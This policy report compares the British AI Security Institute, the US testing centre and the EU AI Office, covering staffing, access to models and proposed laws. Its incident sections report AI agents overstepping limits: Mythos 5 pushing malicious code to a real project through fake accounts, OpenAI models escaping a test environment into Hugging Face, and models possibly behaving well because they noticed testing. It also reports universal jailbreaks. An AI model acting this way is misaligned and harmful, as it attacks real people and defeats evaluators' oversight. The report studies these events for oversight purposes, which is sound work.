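Finding users who would miss the institute if it closed may be the hardest part. Plane crashes keep the public interested in the NTSB, but a testing institute that does its job well has no comparable events to draw attention to it. Ministers may be its keenest readers, but they lose office. The institute should produce things that other people use every month: warnings that hospitals and banks can act on, test software that universities and foreign institutes run, and briefings for opposition politicians as well as the government. Some of this work should take days, because the Office of Technology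 Assessment's two-year reports often came too late to help anyone. The institute should also tell the public about dangerous flaws that developers fixed because of its tests, once it is safe.

An institute with no power to regulate could also issue public recommendations, as the NTSB does. It would address each one to a named developer or government department and, after 90 days, publish the reply or note that there was none. Ministers could immediately require government departments to reply. Developers could still ignore a recommendation, as the FAA effectively did with the DC-10's cargo door, but they would have to do so publicly.

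## What has the British institute achieved, and how secure is it?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has some of what kept older technical agencies effective: skilled staff, one main task and, for now, a prime minister who listens to its advice. But no statute establishes it, and it has no right to see a model that a developer withholds. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and the institute lost its early access for several weeks.

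### From taskforce to institute

The government announced the institute's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large models. That autumn, Hogarth wrote that the science and technology department had employed just one full-time frontier AI researcher in June.

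The first senior recruits came from universities, Downing Street and the AI companies. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became research director, and Oliver Ilott left the prime minister's private office to run the team. Jade Leung came from OpenAI that autumn, and Geoffrey Irving followed from Google DeepMind. Having well-known researchers on staff probably made it easier to recruit others, as did later hiring exceptions and pay allowances.

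| Date | Name | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | 1 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Just over 30 |
| Late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Over 100 |

The institute occasionally announces its headcount but doesn't seem to publish yearly figures, so it is hard to tell when it grew fastest or whether it has stopped growing.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. It also got a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the institute had tested for weapons and hacking abilities from the start and continued to study how AI models persuade people. But a minister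 had changed its name and remit by announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

### Results, and who confirms them

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on tests of more than 30 models. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but jailbreaks were getting harder to find. Breaking one model's biological safeguards took about ten minutes, while breaking those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

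A single developer could hardly have produced this comparison, because it required access to several companies' models and a consistent method over two years. But the institute generally left out the models' names, so a hospital couldn't use the results to choose between two of them. Outsiders also can't repeat tests on versions that were never public.

The institute's joint tests with the US centre are easier to check. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results together. They found that testers could routinely get past Claude's built-in safeguards. A finding from two teams is more reliable than a finding from one, though these two worked closely together and might have missed the same things.

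The best evidence that developers fixed the weaknesses the institute found is their own statements. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the British team had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that it had restructured part of its defences after government testers found a universal jailbreak. The companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, although both like to be seen cooperating with governments.

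Some outside praise for the institute is not fully independent, because it relies on government sources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They take that number from the annual report of the institute's parent department, and they cite the institute's blog for the spread of its tools among non-profits.

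| Claim | Who makes it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 models tested by December 2025 | The institute | Joint reports with the US centre on two of them |
| Dozens of vulnerabilities found before release | Its parent department | OpenAI and Anthropic have described some |
| Other testers use its Inspect software | The institute | Good, since anyone can download and use it |
| Ministers act on its findings | The institute and the government | The prime minister's evidence to Parliament |

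Inspect may be the institute's most durable product. Released as open-source software in May 2024, it gives a model a set of tasks and the tools to attempt them, records everything the model does, and scores the result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Those users would miss the institute's engineers if it closed, which gives it a kind of support that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked in 1995. However, they could keep using the software without the institute, so this protects the work more than the institute itself.

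### When the tests escaped

In July 2026 the institute discovered that AI agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it disclosed this in early August. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) counts 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will install. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

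The agents could do this because the institute had given them internet access, so they would have the same tools as a human attacker. Such access helps staff elicit a model's full ability, but staff responsible for containment have good reason to refuse it. In this case the institute seems to have put realism ahead of containment, and nobody stopped the agents in time.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a rethink of how the institute designs tests and the environments they run in. Several of its teams worked on these changes with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute could then resume most testing. A body that publishes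 little beyond its own test results would have lost most of its output during the pause.

Monitoring tests as they run is a basic precaution, but the institute promised it only after the incident. This was a serious failing for the best-staffed testing institute in the world. Similar incidents at other organisations around the same time make the failing more understandable, but they also suggest that the whole field had underestimated its agents. A testing institute therefore needs security engineers with the authority to stop a test, as well as people skilled at getting models to carry out attacks.

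The institute handled the aftermath much better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often or less clearly.

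This matters for every evaluator because a developer can dismiss bad behaviour in a test by pointing out that the model believed the scenario wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right, since a model that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could also do so after release.

Anthropic carried out its own investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have noticed they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would act outside a test. A government without its own researchers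 would have had only the developer's explanation.

Disclosures like this one also led Anthropic to reassess its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, released on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. The card's summary did not name the British institute.

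### Who left and who stayed

Three of the people who built the institute no longer run it day to day. Irving, its chief scientist, left to start a non-profit research organisation. The institute's careers page lists Gal as a former research director but gives no information on where Gal went.

Leung had two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer for the institute.

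Neither Irving nor Leung left for an AI developer, so their departures offer little support for the usual worries about the revolving door. Losing them still hurts the institute. Leung linked the technical staff to Downing Street, and she left during the dispute over access to American models, when that link was especially useful.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the institute's directors. De Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak's government was setting up the taskforce, so the institute still has someone who knows its origins and Downing Street. But his background is in politics and business, and the directors will need a scientist who can tell a frontier developer that it is wrong. The institute was still looking for a research director in October.

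There is more continuity below the leadership. Two of the six people who investigated Mythos 5, Alexandra Souly and Xander Davies, had also worked on AgentHarm, a 2024 test of how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks, though two people are very weak evidence about a staff of more than a hundred. The institute also produced its hardest network test, Zero Energy, while its leaders were changing, which suggests that the technical teams can work without them for a while.

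### Forty days without an Anthropic model

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release tests, although similar American organisations had access. The institute reportedly also did not get early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

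Two days later Politico revealed the reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The official reasoning was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request. There is no public sign that either the White House or Anthropic was reacting to the July incident in the institute's cyber tests.

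The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. The companies could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report, but it lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's launch in November.

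For Mythos 5.1, buying access after release would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic sold the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards that block much hacking and biology work. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, went only to approved American organisations.

### The case for a law

In November, the cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed giving Britain legal powers. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's "invaluable work" but points out that the institute isn't a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models, reports of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's protection, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their release.

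British prime ministers can also easily move the institute between departments, because it has no legal existence of its own and they can reorganise government without a new law. Its website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the committee that reported on it oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

A right of access would probably have helped in September, but it might not have been enough. The White House made a request, not an order, so a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had good reason to decline. But the American government had already used export controls in June to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models. A company facing both an American ban and a British duty would almost certainly obey the ban and, if necessary, delay its British launch. The committee itself notes that most of the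 leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

Britain has the most leverage over models that companies want to sell there, because it could make testing a condition of sale. It has much less over a model that an American company uses only internally. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is a partial exception.

Compulsion could also make companies less helpful than they are now. Giving the power to punish to a separate regulator could limit that damage. The institute would remain a tester that companies can talk to fairly openly, though they would know its findings might reach the regulator.

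### The directors' letter and the prime minister's choice

On 29 November the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter, which the government published the next day. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

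Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said that humans must remain in control of AI. The transcript, which Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, is the clearest evidence that the institute's advice reaches the top of government, though Burnham also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

The transcript also shows how a cautious finding can be reported as a more confident one. News reports attributed to the letter the statement that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own, spoken after he had quoted a passage that called the prospect highly uncertain. An institute can guard against such errors by publishing its advice in full, as happened here within a day.

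Burnham did not promise the institute any legal powers. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good. Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Until then, companies' cooperation with the institute will be voluntary.

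There is a reasonable argument for this order. The strongest developers are foreign, rules that only Britain imposes are easy to avoid, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But agreement among governments this different may take years or be vague, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027. As an example of what can go wrong in the meantime, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wants a law, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

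The government is giving the institute more to do. It must publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, though they warn against overstretching the technical staff. These jobs are sensible, but the same hundred or so people would have to do them alongside the tests. The latest Budget's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence may pay for more staff, but the government did not announce the institute's share.

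Burnham's reasons for waiting apply to rules for AI companies but much less to the institute's own status. Parliament could give the institute its own law now, without any other country's agreement. Such a law would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, but Parliament could add a right of access later, once Britain knows what the G20 will support.

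## What has happened to the American centre since 2024?

Like the British institute, the American centre has no law of its own, but it has faced much more disruption. The Trump administration has renamed it twice. It lost two leaders between April and July 2026, and in June the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Its staff still kept testing. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published two more assessments in July.

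### An institute full of new staff

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and housed it within NIST. In 2024 the institute drafted guidance for developers, signed its first access agreements, tested models with its British counterpart and joined an international network of similar bodies.

On President Trump's first day back in office, in January 2025, the federal personnel agency suggested that departments consider firing staff who were still on probation. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay on a technology policy blog, pointed out that this included virtually everyone at the institute, because it was so new. A general cut could have removed nearly all its staff without anyone deciding that the government should stop testing AI. The personnel agency later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals,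 and the institute survived. It is unclear whether NIST's dismissals that March included any of the institute's staff.

The essay also defended the institute to sceptical Republicans. It accepted their complaint that Biden's officials had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to misinformation. But the institute's staff mostly worked on catastrophic risks and had no power to regulate anyone. If the administration closed it, the government would soon have to build the same skills somewhere else.

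The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, mainly because Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

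NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among its duties. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. These last two duties give the centre a reason to want American models to look safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same kind of conflict of interest, though the centre's is milder because it doesn't license anything.

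### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he held the post for only four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

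The Commerce Department's account is milder. An official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. The two accounts could both be true, since the White House could have told the department to change its mind. Neither account suggests that Burns was unqualified.

Burns had given up a career at Anthropic for the post, and probably a large sum in unvested shares, seven months before the company's flotation. Anyone at a frontier company considering a senior job at the centre now has to ask whether the White House might fall out with their employer, and faster hiring or better pay won't remove that worry. The administration could have had a legitimate concern about a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, but recusal would have dealt with most of it.

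Fall had experience managing government research, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer who had become NIST's director three weeks before Fall left, has been acting head since.

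It is harder to tell how much expertise the centre has lost below the top. ABC News mentions departures but gives no number. In July, Transformer wrote that the centre was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The centre has less than a third of the British institute's staff, so losing one or two more people at that level would hurt it.

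### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave three other parts of government the job of measuring how well advanced models can hack: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The order told them to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

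The NSA is a sensible choice for some of this work. It has cleared staff and secure computers, and it knows how hostile states attack networks. A centre with $10 million a year can't match that. But testing is most useful when the developer learns about a weakness and fixes it, and under the order a developer might have to wait for the NSA's permission. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful technique secret, a motive the centre doesn't have.

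A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Budd's letter cites reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. In May the Commerce Department had already removed details of the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

Budd, a senator from the president's party, welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House within three weeks of the news to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help American researchers build better tests and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

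The centre's findings also seem to have had little effect on the government's biggest AI decision of the summer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations mattered little. No law required any of them to consult the centre.

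### What still came out

The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model released a month earlier. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Its safeguards allowed it to help write software that exploits security flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

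Six days later the centre and the UK institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on the latest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They managed this within a week of the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The version they updated in August gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
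|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws, out of 41, for which the model's exploit could run any code | 0 | – | 20 on average |

Kimi K3, which anyone can run on their own computers, completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so its overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores.

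In the autumn the centre published guidance on methods. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without instruction during training or testing. One is to check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents, as the UK institute did during its two-month pause. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and invited comments on the draft guidance until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model's help.

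ABC News therefore went too far in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any particular model between August and early December. Both July assessments were of Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. The focus on Chinese models may predate the halt, because the only model assessment in NIST's list of updates from the first half of 2026 was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the text of the White House's instruction, outsiders can't tell whether it exempted Chinese models or officials relaxed it in July.

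The centre also seems to be saying less about Chinese models. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told it to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained that the centre's latest evaluations left this out. He asked the commerce secretary to explain, by 1 September, the omission, the blocked reports and the changes of leader.

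### Moving towards the White House

In October the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the report, adding that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes AI policy.

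The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under an informal arrangement, if a worrying test result is never published, Congress may not know whether to question Raman, who is formally in charge, or the White House. Cairncross's office was also behind September's request to keep new models from the UK institute, which suggests it is willing to control who tests which models.

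Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the White House has reportedly stopped some reports and removed a director. Staff who saw this might soften a finding without being told to.

Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly good, because the centre did careful work in June but had little influence on the outcome, and officials closer to the decision-makers may have more. The British institute's close ties to the prime minister have not stopped it from publishing.

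The administration's budget request for 2027 would also raise the centre's funding to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The request includes 34 new posts for AI work. On the assumptions in the budget for a 100-person centre, $27 million would pay for about 39 technical staff and what they need. The administration proposed this increase alongside a 54 per cent cut to NIST as a whole, though about two-thirds of that cut came from the end of one-off projects.

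The request dates from April, so the October move can't have caused it. The request also set aside $5 million for research and for "publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later, the White House reportedly stopped the centre from publishing such evaluations. Congress would still have to approve the money.

The other argument in the administration's favour is the need for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers choose a model and copy its methods, and developers may share more information if they trust the government to keep it confidential. This justifies withholding details and sometimes delaying a report, but it is a poor reason to withhold every conclusion. The UK institute published its Zero Energy results without giving attackers instructions.

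The centre's own July reports weaken the argument further. In them, the centre disclosed that two downloadable Chinese models would help with hacking, which is at least as useful to a criminal as the same news about a model that OpenAI can monitor and restrict. A need to hide dangerous abilities also doesn't explain why the centre would stop publishing what it finds about Chinese propaganda. The public evidence favours the critics on publication and the defenders on influence, though the White House may have better reasons that it hasn't given.

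### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to establish the centre by statute. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would also allow the centre up to $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

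The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so most Democrats do not support it. Transformer reported that, as of mid-July, its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

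No bill to establish the centre appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a House bill, is specific enough to compare with the centre's recent troubles. The table makes this comparison using the bill's April version.

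| Trouble | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Threat to probationary staff in 2025 | No, because new staff would still have been on probation |
| Two changes of name | Probably, since the law would fix the name |
| Removal of Burns | No |
| Halt to public reports | Probably not |
| Little influence in June | No, since nobody would have to consult the centre |
| White House reporting lines | Only a formal transfer away from NIST |
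| Closure by announcement | Yes, for six years, after which the law would expire |

The bill would make NIST's director, or someone the director designates, head of the centre. The president appoints NIST's director, so the White House could have had Burns replaced just as quickly under the bill. Raman's temporary arrangement would also be normal, and Congress would have no vacancy to object to.

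The bill lists evaluations among the things the centre "may" do and doesn't require it to release any results. The centre's only regular report to Congress would cover its budget, goals and measures of performance. One clause could help a little by requiring the centre to follow federal rules on scientific integrity, with a confidential and anonymous way for staff or outsiders to report violations. An official who saw someone rewrite a finding could use it, but it would do much less about an open instruction to keep a report secret for security reasons.

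The bill wouldn't give the centre a right to see models either, since it explicitly doesn't require companies to share any data. It would also bar federal and state agencies from regulating a company using information that the company gave the centre. This might make developers more open with testers, who could promise that their findings won't lead to a fine. But officials could have proof that a model is dangerous and be unable to use it to regulate the company that supplied the model.

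A smaller provision of the bill would authorise $10 million for 2027, the same amount the centre gets now, though Congress would still have to appropriate it. Another would give NIST two more years, until August 2029, to use its special power to hire 15 technical experts.

Transformer argues that a law would help insulate the centre from political influence, but that depends heavily on what the law contains. A bill like Lieu's would make the centre hard to close and might reassure recruits who remember 2025, but the White House could still choose its leader and suppress its reports. Congress could do more by requiring a public summary of every test, with a classified annex for anything that would help an attacker. That requirement would have made an order like the one reported in June illegal.

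## How does the European AI Office staff a regulator with legal powers?

The European AI Office can demand access to a company's model and fine the company for refusing, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre can do. But it has far fewer technical staff than the UK institute, and by December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months. It has sent companies several rounds of questions and doesn't appear to have published a test of any model.

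### What the law allows

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes the first three powers in the table, and the Chinese business news site Yicai lists the fourth.

| Article | What the Office can do | What it needs from staff |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Someone who can spot what an answer leaves out |
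| 92 | Evaluate the model and require access to it | People who can test a frontier model |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Someone who can judge whether a fix works |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Lawyers, with evidence that will stand up in court |

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

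Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Office's powers over general-purpose models still started on time.

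It is unclear how far these powers cover a model before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found it unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Stan, however, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the exemption is as broad as the Times suggests, the Office's legal right to a model begins only after the UK institute's voluntary pre-deployment test is over.

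### Who works there

When the Office began work in June 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number.

| Date | Whole Office | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, May 2024 | Over 140 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 |
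| July 2026 | – | 36 |

The 2025 figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The spring figures come from a reply to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) gave the lowest number in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so either the unit had lost people or the two sources counted differently.

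Most of the Office's staff don't examine frontier models, since the Office also has units for subjects such as robotics research and innovation. Virkkunen said that a majority of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That could be as few as 21 of the unit's 40 people. The UK institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical.

Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements. The top of that range is about £89,000, roughly what the UK institute pays at the second of its five technical levels. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. But András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from companies. The Office also seems to have no equivalent of the British technical allowance.

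Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must normally be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, whereas the UK institute can hire almost anyone for a technical job. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, pointed out that there are few European AI experts, and that many prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

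The Office has still recruited some strong people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two of its staff moved the other way in 2025.

The most senior technical posts were vacant the longest. The safety unit had no head from the Office's opening until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Its first head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a background in digital policy. Applications for lead scientific adviser, the person meant to guide model testing, closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the post was still vacant. It went to Alessandro Abate, a professor who works on verifying and controlling automated systems, as enforcement began in August 2026 (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific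 Advisor at The AI Office*). Neither post was filled when the Office's code of practice for developers took effect in August 2025.

The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The new posts are for lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists, all hired as contract agents, who can normally stay at the Commission for at most six years. Filling every post would bring the two units to about 111 people, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

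### Sixty part-time experts

In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the Office on which models are risky and how to test them. The Commission can also appoint individual members to carry out evaluations.

Nationality rules are looser for the panel than for staff. Up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The European Commission's list of members includes 11 such people, one below the limit, among them the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Commission evidently wanted expertise it would have struggled to hire under its staff rules.

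Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare:

- jobs, consulting and advisory posts in the field over the past five years
- research funding over the same period, including money that went to their university or institute
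- current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, or 5 per cent of its votes
- relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents

The Commission publishes members' declarations. The question about an institute's funding partly fills the gap that American law leaves for staff on loan. But members who own shares don't automatically have to sell them. The Commission decides whether to reject the applicant, keep them out of particular work or accept that there is no conflict. Former employees of developers can serve, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

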